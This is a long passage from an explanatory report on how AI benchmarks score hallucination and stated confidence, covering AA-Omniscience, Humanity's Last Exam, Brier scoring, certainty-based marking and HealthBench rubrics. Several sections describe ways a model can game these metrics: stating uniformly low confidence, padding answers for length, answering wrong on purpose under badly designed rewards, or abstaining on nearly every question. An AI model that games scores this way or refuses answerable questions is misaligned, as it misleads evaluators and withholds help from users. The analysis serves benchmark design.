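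It is harder to show that the ranking caused this. OpenAI had its own reasons to discourage guessing, since its researchers published their argument against binary grading two months before AA-Omniscience appeared. The timing doesn't suggest a quick response either, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with rates of 86% and 92%, well after the launch. Developers do pay attention to Artificial Analysis's rankings in general, and bb.lv reports that OpenAI gave the company early access to GPT-5.5, but nobody has shown that a developer trained a model to do better on this one.

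A developer that did want to improve its ranking would probably look first at the Intelligence Index, the company's best-known score, which combines nine benchmarks. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 of its 100 points, with up to 10 for accuracy and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. The index does not use the net score. System Z would get the full 5 points for declining every question, one fewer than System A would get for 60 right answers. System B would get 9.4.

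This formula can also penalise a model for knowing more. Fable 5.2, with about 79% right, 12% wrong and 9% neither, earns 10.04 points. If it learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and its total would fall to 10.00. The loss is too small to influence anyone's training, but the same change would raise the net score by a point.

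Experiments on smaller models suggest what could happen if a developer trained mainly for a low hallucination rate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning on medical multiple-choice questions and varied the reward for "I don't know". At a reward of 0.3, one model with about 2 billion parameters abstained on every question. A larger model abstained on 41%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but it also gave fewer right answers. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led a model that searches for information to refuse 99.9% of the time. All three changes would improve the hallucination rate, but the first and third would make the model useless because it would answer almost nothing.

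Training can also reduce errors without this loss. *KARL* (2026) describes a method that rewards abstention according to what a model knows. On one set of factual questions, the method cut Llama 3.1's hallucination rate by 38.6% and raised its accuracy by 4.0%. A developer can recognise such an improvement only by checking both accuracy and the hallucination rate.

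## Humanity's Last Exam: asking the model how sure it is

On AA-Omniscience, a wrong answer loses the model one point whether it was almost certain or guessing. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, also prompts the model to state a percentage confidence with each answer. Its leaderboard compares these percentages with how often the model is right. The resulting calibration error is less informative about a model than it seems, and other ways of scoring stated confidence work better.

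### The questions and the leaderboard

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), includes a question about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the organisers considered it only if the models failed.

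The model has to give an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. A model judge compares the answer with a stored one and marks it right or wrong. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard ranks models by accuracy and lists the calibration error beside it. Some testers leave out the calibration error. EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, prompts models for a confidence score on the exam but lists accuracy as its only metric.

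### Calculating the calibration error

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To measure how far a model departs from this, a tester:

1. sorts the answers by stated confidence and divides them into groups, called bins, so that each bin holds answers with similar confidence;
2. finds the gap in each bin between the average stated confidence and the percentage of right answers;
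3. squares the gaps and averages them, counting each bin in proportion to the number of answers in it;
4. takes the square root.

This is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. Expected calibration error, which Sakai (2024) describes as probably the most widely used measure, averages the gaps without squaring them.

Suppose Systems A and B retake their 100-question test and have to answer every question. They give the same answers, and 60 are right. A states 90% confidence every time. B states 90% confidence on 65 questions, of which it gets 55 right, and 10% on the other 35, of which it gets 5 right.

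All of A's answers fall into one bin, with a gap of 90 − 60 = 30 points, so its calibration error is 30. B's answers fall into two bins. In the first, 84.6% of the answers are right, a gap of 5.4 points. In the second, 14.3% are right, a gap of 4.3 points. B's calibration error is √(0.65 × 5.4² + 0.35 × 4.3²), or about 5.

### Results so far

The early results below come from the benchmark's paper, and those for May 2026 from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which copied them from the leaderboard. The last two rows show the leaderboard in early December. The final column gives each model's error rate, which is also the calibration error it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

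| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second-highest accuracy, December 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
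| Highest accuracy, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Calibration errors have fallen a great deal, partly because accuracy has risen. A model that is always certain has a smaller calibration error when it is right more often. The most accurate model has an error of 39, only six points lower than if it had claimed certainty on every question. The model in second place has an error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with almost the same accuracy, has an error of 51.

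The way the organisers chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If a tester keeps only the 20 it got wrong and asks them again, the model will probably repeat most of its answers with the same confidence, and nearly all will be wrong. This effect should be strongest for the models that contributors used to filter the questions, and weaker for later ones.

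Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, reviewed the chemistry and biology questions and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. Those subjects make up 18% of HLE, so these answers would account for about 5% of the whole exam.

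FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions. The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, a revised version of the full exam last updated on 17 September 2026. It corrects errors found by outside experts and internal checks, and replaces some easy questions with harder ones. A model that states the same confidence on the harder questions will have a larger calibration error, so scores on HLE-Rolling and the original exam are not comparable.

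### A low calibration error is not enough

A System C that gave the same 100 answers as A and B but stated 60% confidence every time would have a calibration error of zero, because 60% of its answers would be right. Its confidence scores would be useless for deciding which answers to check. B's scores are far more useful for this, even though its calibration error is 5.

Something like this happened when OpenAI released o3 in 2025. Its calibration error on HLE was 34, much lower than that of earlier models. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini*, compared it with what each model would have got if a program had replaced its confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100:

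| Model | Error with its own confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 34 | 36 |

Three of the models did much worse than random, and o3 was not significantly better. Its confidence scores were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, and answers with high scores were not clearly more likely to be right. Han and colleagues point out that models get most HLE questions wrong, so stating lower confidence is enough to reduce the error.

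On an easy test, a model that always states high confidence gets a low calibration error. The researchers also tested o1 on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. It stated close to 100% confidence on almost every answer and got 96% right, so its calibration error was only 4. The error was low because the questions were easier, not because o1 had become better at judging its own answers.

This matters when people use the calibration error as a score in its own right. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of risky behaviour, one of which measures miscalibration on HLE. A developer could improve that part of the index by training a model to state lower confidence in every answer, even if its stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

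### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, avoids this problem by scoring each answer separately. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

A right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The three systems score:

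- A: (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33
- B: (55 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.13
- C: (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24

B is now ahead of C, and both are ahead of A, although all three have the same accuracy.

A model also gets its best expected Brier score by stating its real probability of being right. Call that probability p. If the model states q, its expected score is:

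p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the second term. The first term is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If a tester leaves out the squaring and uses the plain distance between q and y, the expected score becomes p + q(1 − 2p). When p is above one half, this score falls as q rises, so a model that is 60% sure would get its best (lowest) expected score by stating 100%.

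A tester can judge a system's Brier score by comparing it with the score the system would get if it gave its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. For accuracy a, that baseline is a(1 − a), or 0.24 for our three systems. A's score of 0.33 is worse than the baseline, so its confidence scores are worse than having none. The Brier score can't replace accuracy, because a system that answered every question wrong with 0% confidence would get a perfect 0.

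### Certainty-based marking in medical exams

*Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (Gardner-Medwin, 1995) describes a scheme, used with medical students in London, that combines correctness and confidence in one mark. The student chooses a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3 for each answer. A right answer scores that many marks, and a wrong one scores 0, −2 or −6 respectively.

If p is the student's probability of being right, the expected marks are:

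- level 1: p
- level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

Level 2 beats level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, which means p > 2/3. Level 3 beats level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, which means p > 4/5. Students therefore gain nothing by exaggerating or understating their certainty. *Using certainty-based marking*, the guide to the version in Moodle's teaching software, explains that the scheme uses numbers because words such as "sure" mean different things to different people.

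System A is 90% sure of everything, so it would choose level 3 throughout and score 60 × 3 − 40 × 6 = −60. B would choose level 3 for 65 answers and level 1 for the rest, and score 55 × 3 − 10 × 6 + 5 × 1 = 110. C would choose level 1 throughout and score 60. The order is the same as under the Brier score, but here the "banana" system gets 0 out of 300. A wrong answer at level 1 earns 0, the same as an unanswered question, so guessing at level 1 never lowers the score. Students are meant to label their guesses under this scheme, whereas the penalties proposed for SimpleQA are meant to make models withhold them.

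Gardner-Medwin analysed 107 sessions in which students practised on true-or-false physiology questions. On average they used the levels as intended:

| Certainty level | Best when the chance of being right is | Students were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50–67% | 56% |
| 2 | 67–80% | 71% |
| 3 | above 80% | 83% |

The students used the system voluntarily and anonymously, and people who choose to practise may be better at judging their own knowledge. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) has stronger evidence from 17 real exams, each with more than 300 students. Reliability, a measure of how consistently the questions rank the students, was 92.4% with certainty-based marks and 88.7% when examiners counted only right answers. Certainty-based marks on half the questions also predicted marks on the other half better than counts of right answers did, especially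 for the weakest third of students.

Examiners did not apply the penalties in full. They raised the marks of students who had chosen the wrong certainty level too often, by 1.2% on average, so that nobody could fail just for misjudging their certainty. Underconfidence required adjustments of more than 2% on 18% of papers, and overconfidence on 3.1%. These students, who had practised the scheme beforehand, tended to be underconfident, unlike language models on HLE, which tended to be overconfident.

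There is less evidence that the scheme helps students learn. *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019) found that students liked the course more but did no better in the final exam. In *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022), 78% of students considered the marking fair and 94% considered it useful, though most would need more practice before using it in a graded exam.

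Teaching can make students more confident in their wrong answers. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* followed five groups of students through a single course unit, and this happened in all five. Only two groups became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Training with a reward for calibration

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed subtracting the Brier score from that reward. A model then earns y − (q − y)² for each answer, where q is its stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In their experiments, this greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on kinds of questions not covered in training. Training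 on correctness alone made calibration worse.

The reward needs both parts. Suppose a model is considering three answers to a question, with a 70% chance, a 30% chance and no chance of being right, and states those probabilities accurately. Its expected rewards are:

| Chance of being right | Brier part only | Correctness and Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

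If the reward has only the Brier part, the model does best by giving an answer it knows is wrong and saying so. With both parts, the expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p − p(1 − p) = p² when the model states that probability, so it does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability.

Not every proper rule works when added to a reward for correctness. The logarithmic rule, which Gardner-Medwin's marks roughly follow for true-or-false questions, scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence, the correctness reward plus the natural logarithm averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so training could teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

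### Stated confidence, behaviour and internal signals

A model may state one level of confidence and act on another, as the models in the RiskEval study did when deciding whether to answer. The percentage it states may therefore be just more text, generated because the prompt asks for it.

The wording of the prompt can change how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence scores on GSM8K, its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, although its accuracy barely changed and it never gave the explanations. A developer who relies on stated confidence should therefore test it with the prompt the product uses.

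The percentage can be useful for filtering answers if it predicts which ones are right, even if it doesn't reflect anything the model acts on. The Brier score tests this directly by comparing each percentage with whether the answer was right.

Testers can also estimate confidence without asking the model how sure it is. They can ask the same question many times and see how often the answer recurs. According to Han and colleagues, this gave better-calibrated estimates on SimpleQA, but doing it on HLE would take 100 times as much computing. Testers can also use the probabilities the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes.

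These internal probabilities may not be better. Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, which collects published results, lists several methods from January 2026. The last column below shows how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the confidence figure | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
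| Stated by the model | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Token probabilities in the last step | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
| A calibration method called HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The token probabilities did slightly worse than the model's stated confidence on all three measures. HTC almost eliminated the calibration error but was only a little better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so most of its improvement must have come from giving lower confidence overall. A model that gets 10% of questions right could also achieve a Brier score of 0.09 by stating 10% confidence every time.

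### "Don't Pass@k": a category for confident errors

Token probabilities also make it possible to record confident errors as an outcome of their own. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, gives unstable rankings when there are few attempts. They propose sorting every attempt into a category, giving each category a weight, and estimating the model's average score along with its uncertainty. One of their 12 sets of categories, called Conf-Wrong Penalty, has four:

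- invalid, such as endless repetition or an irrelevant reply;
- wrong with high confidence;
- wrong with low confidence;
- correct.

The tester chooses the weights. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a confident error −1, and the other two categories 0. A model attempts a question eight times and gives three correct answers, four confident errors and one hesitant error. The method adds one to the count in each category to avoid extreme estimates when there are few attempts. The counts go from 3, 4, 1 and 0 to 4, 5, 2 and 1, which total 12, so the estimated score is (4 − 5)/12, or about −0.08. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner between two models if the ranges of uncertainty around their scores overlap.

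The measure of confidence is bits per token, the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. A token with a probability of 50% counts as 1 bit and one with a probability of 90% as about 0.15 bits, so a lower average means higher confidence. A wrong answer counts as highly confident if its average is no higher than the 60th percentile among wrong answers on that dataset.

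About 60% of the wrong answers on any dataset therefore fall below the cut-off, however confident the models were. Researchers can use the category to compare how often different models make confident errors on the same questions, but not to tell whether such errors are becoming rarer over time. The measure also averages over the whole reply. In a long mathematical solution, most tokens are routine algebra, which can hide the model's uncertainty about the one step that decides the answer.

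Another weakness of the Conf-Wrong Penalty as an incentive is that it puts all correct answers in one category, so a model loses nothing by being hesitant about them. A model trained on this score could turn confident errors into hesitant ones just by becoming less certain of everything. Conf-Calibrated, another of the 12 sets, also divides correct answers by confidence, so a tester can give more credit for those the model was sure of.

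Hariri and colleagues used the categories to score open models on problems from four mathematics competitions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking came first under every set of categories they compared, and its lead over second place was largest under the Conf-Wrong Penalty. The choice of categories affected the lower ranks more. For example, the high-effort version of gpt-oss-20b overtook OpenThinker2-32B when the categories gave more weight to confidence.

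### Answers with more than one claim

HLE's answers are short so that a judge can mark them right or wrong, but even a short answer can contain several claims. One chemistry question asks for the type of reaction in each of three steps. A model that is 90% confident in each step should state about 73% confidence in the whole answer, if its errors are independent. If it gets one step wrong, the single percentage doesn't show which step it was less confident in.

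The problem is much worse in ordinary use. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 36%. A model that stated 36% would be well calibrated, but the figure would make a mostly accurate answer look unreliable and wouldn't tell the reader which claims to check.

A tester can instead ask for a confidence figure on each claim and calculate the Brier score across them. Someone then has to divide the answer into claims and check each one, and the model can improve its score by adding obvious facts it is sure of. The Brier score also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong drug dose counts no more than a wrong publication date.

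## HealthBench: rubrics that add and subtract points

A long medical answer can be mostly true and still contain one dangerous claim. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, grades each answer against a rubric that adds points for merits and subtracts points for faults. This gives much more detail than a pass/fail grade, but good advice on other points can offset a dangerous error.

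### The rubrics and the formula

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in which a patient or clinician asks a chatbot about health. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Together the rubrics have 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese.

Each criterion has a weight between −10 and +10. Positive criteria describe what a good answer should do, and negative ones describe faults. A model judge, originally GPT-4.1, considers one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it, with no partial credit. An answer "meets" a negative criterion by committing the fault. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that runs in Inspect, gives the calculation:

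- score for one conversation = total weight of all the criteria met ÷ total weight of the positive criteria
- overall score = the average over all conversations, clipped to the range from 0 to 1

HealthBench clips only the average to between 0 and 100%, so a conversation with a negative score counts in full. If four conversations score 55%, 50%, 0% and −45%, the overall score is 15%. Clipping each one at zero first would give 26%. The upper limit never matters, because no conversation can score above 100%, but the lower limit can hide how badly a weak model did. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI reported a score of 0.0 for GPT-4o, whose average before clipping may have been negative.

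### When good advice outweighs an error

Suppose a parent asks about a child's ear infection, and a physician writes this rubric:

- +10: lists the symptoms that need urgent care
- +6: explains when to see a doctor if the child doesn't improve
- +4: explains that most ear infections clear up without antibiotics
- −9: recommends aspirin, which can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in children

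| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four criteria, including the one about aspirin | 10 + 6 + 4 − 9 = 11 | 55% |
| Lists the urgent symptoms and adds nothing else | 10 | 50% |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0% |
| Recommends aspirin and adds nothing else | −9 | −45% |

Recommending aspirin lowers the first answer's score by 45 percentage points, but that answer still scores higher than the cautious one. Even with the lowest weight available, −10, the physician could only make the two answers tie, because the first answer gets 10 points that the second doesn't. The error also lowers the score less when the rubric is longer. If the positive criteria added up to 60 points instead of 20, recommending aspirin would lower the score by only 15 percentage points.

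The weights imply a confidence threshold, as an error penalty does. If a statement earns 4 points when right and loses 9 when wrong, including it raises the expected score when the model is more than 69% sure of it. If the rubric has no criterion for the wrong version, the threshold falls to zero and a wrong guess loses no points, just as under binary grading.

Letting an answer's merits offset its faults is reasonable when the reader can use the good parts despite the bad ones. The sample rubric in Inspect Evals deducts 2 points for an overly technical explanation, and few patients would reject a useful answer for that reason. Offsetting can be reasonable even for serious errors. A parent who gets the list of urgent symptoms along with the bad advice about aspirin may be better off than one who gets no answer, because the list could save the child's life.

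The first two answers, by contrast, both contain the list, and the first answer's extra advice doesn't make aspirin safer. It may even make the error more convincing, since a parent who finds the rest of the answer accurate has less reason to doubt the part about aspirin. Testers who don't want good advice to offset such an error can use a gate, as Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark does for false statements. ClinConsensus gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria, but that threshold penalises thin answers and wouldn't penalise the aspirin error.

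Two of OpenAI's 2025 models differed in much the same way as the first two answers. OpenAI measured inaccuracies on HealthBench Hard separately from the rubric score:

| Model | Score on HealthBench Hard | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.6% | 12.9% |
| gpt-5-main | 25.5% | 3.6% |

o3 scored six points higher on the rubric, although its error rate was more than three times as high. Someone choosing by rubric score alone would have picked the model that made more false statements.

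### Agreement between the judge and physicians

To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met 34 criteria for important behaviours, such as sending a patient to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In 77% of these judgements, the physician decided that the answer met the criterion, so a useless judge that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

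OpenAI therefore used macro F1, which is the mean of two F-scores, one for the "met" verdicts and one for the "not met" verdicts. An F-score is the same kind of average that SimpleQA uses. The judge that always answers "met" would get 0.87 on the first and 0 on the second, or about 0.44 overall, while GPT-4.1 got 0.709.

The model judge agrees with physicians roughly as often as physicians agree with each other. In the benchmark's own analysis, agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between pairs of physicians and between the model and physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas used a different calculation and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Replacing the model with a physician would not obviously make the grades more reliable.

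The particular case accounted for 81.8% of the variation in the physicians' grades, the criterion for 15.8%, and the person grading for only 2.4%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the cause. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations should help, but probably not much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

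The choice of judge can still change a model's score a lot. Inspect Evals used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the judge on 250 conversations from HealthBench Hard and got 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 2% in the original paper. On the full benchmark, the cheaper judge gave o3 a lower score, 50.5% instead of 60%. Some of these differences may come from the smaller sample. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system built from several models, reports that the system scored differently with GPT-5.4 as the judge than with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding guidance about answer length improved the score with one judge but not the other.

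### Worst-of-k: the poorest of several answers

HealthBench has a measure called worst-of-k for models that usually give good medical advice but occasionally give bad advice. It takes k answers to the same question, keeps the lowest score and averages these lowest scores over all the questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* explains that this is useful because a single bad answer can matter more than many good ones in medicine. TechRound reported when the benchmark came out that, with 16 answers per question, the worst could score a third below the average.

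Suppose a model answers the question about the ear infection five times. Three answers score 100%, one scores 80%, and one meets all four criteria, including the one about aspirin, and scores 55%. To estimate worst-of-2, a tester takes the lower score in each of the ten possible pairs. That score is 55 in four pairs, 80 in three and 100 in three, which averages 76. The table compares this model with one that gives the cautious 50% answer every time:

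| | Average | Worst-of-2 | Worst-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends aspirin in one answer out of five | 87% | 76% | 55% |
| Always gives the cautious answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first model is erratic, which is visible in its worst-of-5 score but not in its average. But the model that sometimes recommends aspirin still scores higher, because its worst answer also gets credit for everything else in it. A low worst-of-k score is ambiguous too, since an answer can score 55% by leaving things out or by adding something dangerous. A tester has to read the worst answers to find out which happened.

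### Longer answers and the latest scores

A long answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. HealthBench sorts its criteria into five groups, and completeness is the largest, with 39% of the total, compared with 33% for accuracy. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13%, according to Inspect Evals, perhaps partly because they tend to write briefly. Physicians who could use April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as the models alone.

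OpenAI concedes the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could use long answers to raise scores without making a model safer or more useful, and it adjusts the scores for length:

adjusted score = score − r × (characters − 2,000) / 500

OpenAI estimated r by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. The estimate is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians. For HealthBench Consensus, which uses only the 34 criteria that the physicians checked, it is 0.20, so length hardly affects the score.

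| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, unadjusted | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| HealthBench, adjusted | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Professional, unadjusted | 40.7 | 56.6 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 38.4 | 54.0 |

On HealthBench, about two-thirds of the newer model's adjusted gain of 3.6 points came from giving shorter answers. Its unadjusted score is well below the 67.2 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5-thinking in 2025. The August models were probably tested at a low reasoning setting, and their answers averaged only about 1,500 characters, so the lower score doesn't show that the models have become worse at medicine.

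If OpenAI applied the length adjustment to very short answers, a system that replied "I don't know" to everything would gain roughly 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on HealthBench Hard. MDIA also questions the assumption that every additional 500 characters should lower the score by the same amount. It recommends checking the relation between length and quality with clinicians, and not penalizing the length of references that help a reader verify the answer.

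Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) created HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks in clinical consultation, documentation and research. In about a third of them, physicians were trying to make a model fail. At least three physicians reviewed each task, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Specialists also wrote answers, with unlimited time and web access. The best system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, scored higher than the specialists.

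Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, lists adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra at its launch, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. The GPT-6 Astra score may be out of date. OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results on 22 September 2026 because it had run the tests with a wrong setting.

### Who decides the weights?

Which of the first two answers about the ear infection scores higher depends on small differences in how one physician weighted the criteria. If the lesser criteria had been worth 5 and 3 points instead of 6 and 4, the answer with the aspirin would have scored 9/18, or 50%, and the cautious one 10/18, or 56%. Few physicians could justify choosing one set of points over the other.

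*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for weighting each point "without a transparent rationale", so that different rubrics may follow different standards. It proposes generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, using the strength of the evidence behind each recommendation, which would make each criterion traceable to its source. But strong evidence for a recommendation doesn't show how much harm results from leaving it out, and someone would still have to convert that harm into points. Physicians have direct experience of such harm, which is a good reason to involve them.

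The wording of criteria also causes problems. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a model to look for faults in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional. The model flagged 29.6% of the criteria for combining several requirements and 65.4% for being too rigid or poorly matched to the task. If one criterion requires an answer to list the urgent symptoms and give a date for a follow-up visit, an answer that does only one must get either all of the points or none. The percentages depend on what the model classified as a fault, but a yes-or-no verdict on two requirements clearly loses information.

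### False statements that no criterion anticipated

A negative criterion catches an error only if its author anticipated it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss errors. They had o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical benchmark. Another model then inserted one error into each answer without seeing the rubric, for example by changing a dose or inventing a study. The researchers graded both versions with each benchmark's own rubric and judge.

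On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The researchers summarised the results as the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HealthBench did best, at 0.599, which means the original answer won only about 20 percentage points more often than the altered one. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, possibly because its rubrics average about two criteria per task, compared with 11 in HealthBench.

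Most of these errors were serious. Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed a sample of 117 altered answers, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80% of the reviews, they thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Every reviewer thought the same of wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, such as a blood pressure target, yet the rubrics were especially poor at detecting these two kinds of error. The rubrics did better when an answer recommended the wrong treatment or told a patient to wait when the symptoms needed attention, because physicians often foresee such mistakes and write criteria about them.

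A better judge would not solve this. Farrow and colleagues regraded part of the HealthBench set with two other models as judges, and ties were still the most common result. Adding a general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers every error in principle, but the judge then has no facts to check the answer against and must rely on its own medical knowledge.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they added criteria for the kinds of error they had inserted. With these criteria, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but in practice no tester knows in advance which kinds of error to look for. The judge also flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended.

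The second remedy split each answer into separate claims and checked them by web search. It was tested on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. It identified the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct, but a tester would have many claims to review by hand.

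These were artificial errors, and real models may make more predictable ones. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how OpenAI supplements rubrics with panels of physicians, who compare answers directly, and with automatic checks for factual errors in real conversations. In the August tests, a judge with web access found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, on prompts that OpenAI had chosen because models tend to get them wrong. Sol's unadjusted HealthBench score was only 1.2 points higher than Instant's. The two figures come from different prompts and aren't directly comparable, but a large drop in factual errors can evidently accompany a small change in a rubric score.

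A similar problem arose in machine translation when output became so fluent that mistranslations were easy to overlook. Many researchers in that field adopted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which trained annotators compare a translation with the original and mark every error as minor, major or critical. Under one common set of weights, these errors deduct 1, 5 and 25 points. If a translated leaflet leaves out the "not" in "do not give aspirin to children", the annotator can mark a critical error, which deducts 25 points, even if nobody foresaw that mistake. Good sentences elsewhere earn no points to offset it, although MQM scores are often averaged over the length of the text, which dilutes a single error much as a long rubric does. Unlike these annotators, a physician grading a chatbot's answer usually has no original text to check against, and has to know or look up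 whether each claim is true.

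## Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark: a false statement cancels the score

On HealthBench, good advice elsewhere in an answer can make up for a dangerous error. A gate prevents this by setting the whole score to zero if an answer contains such an error. In May 2026, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which tests agents on work that law firms usually give to junior lawyers. Under Harvey's rules, a document that fails any criterion scores zero. A later version by Artificial Analysis adds a gate that also sets the score to zero for a single serious false statement about the client's papers.

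### An acquisition memo with 57 criteria

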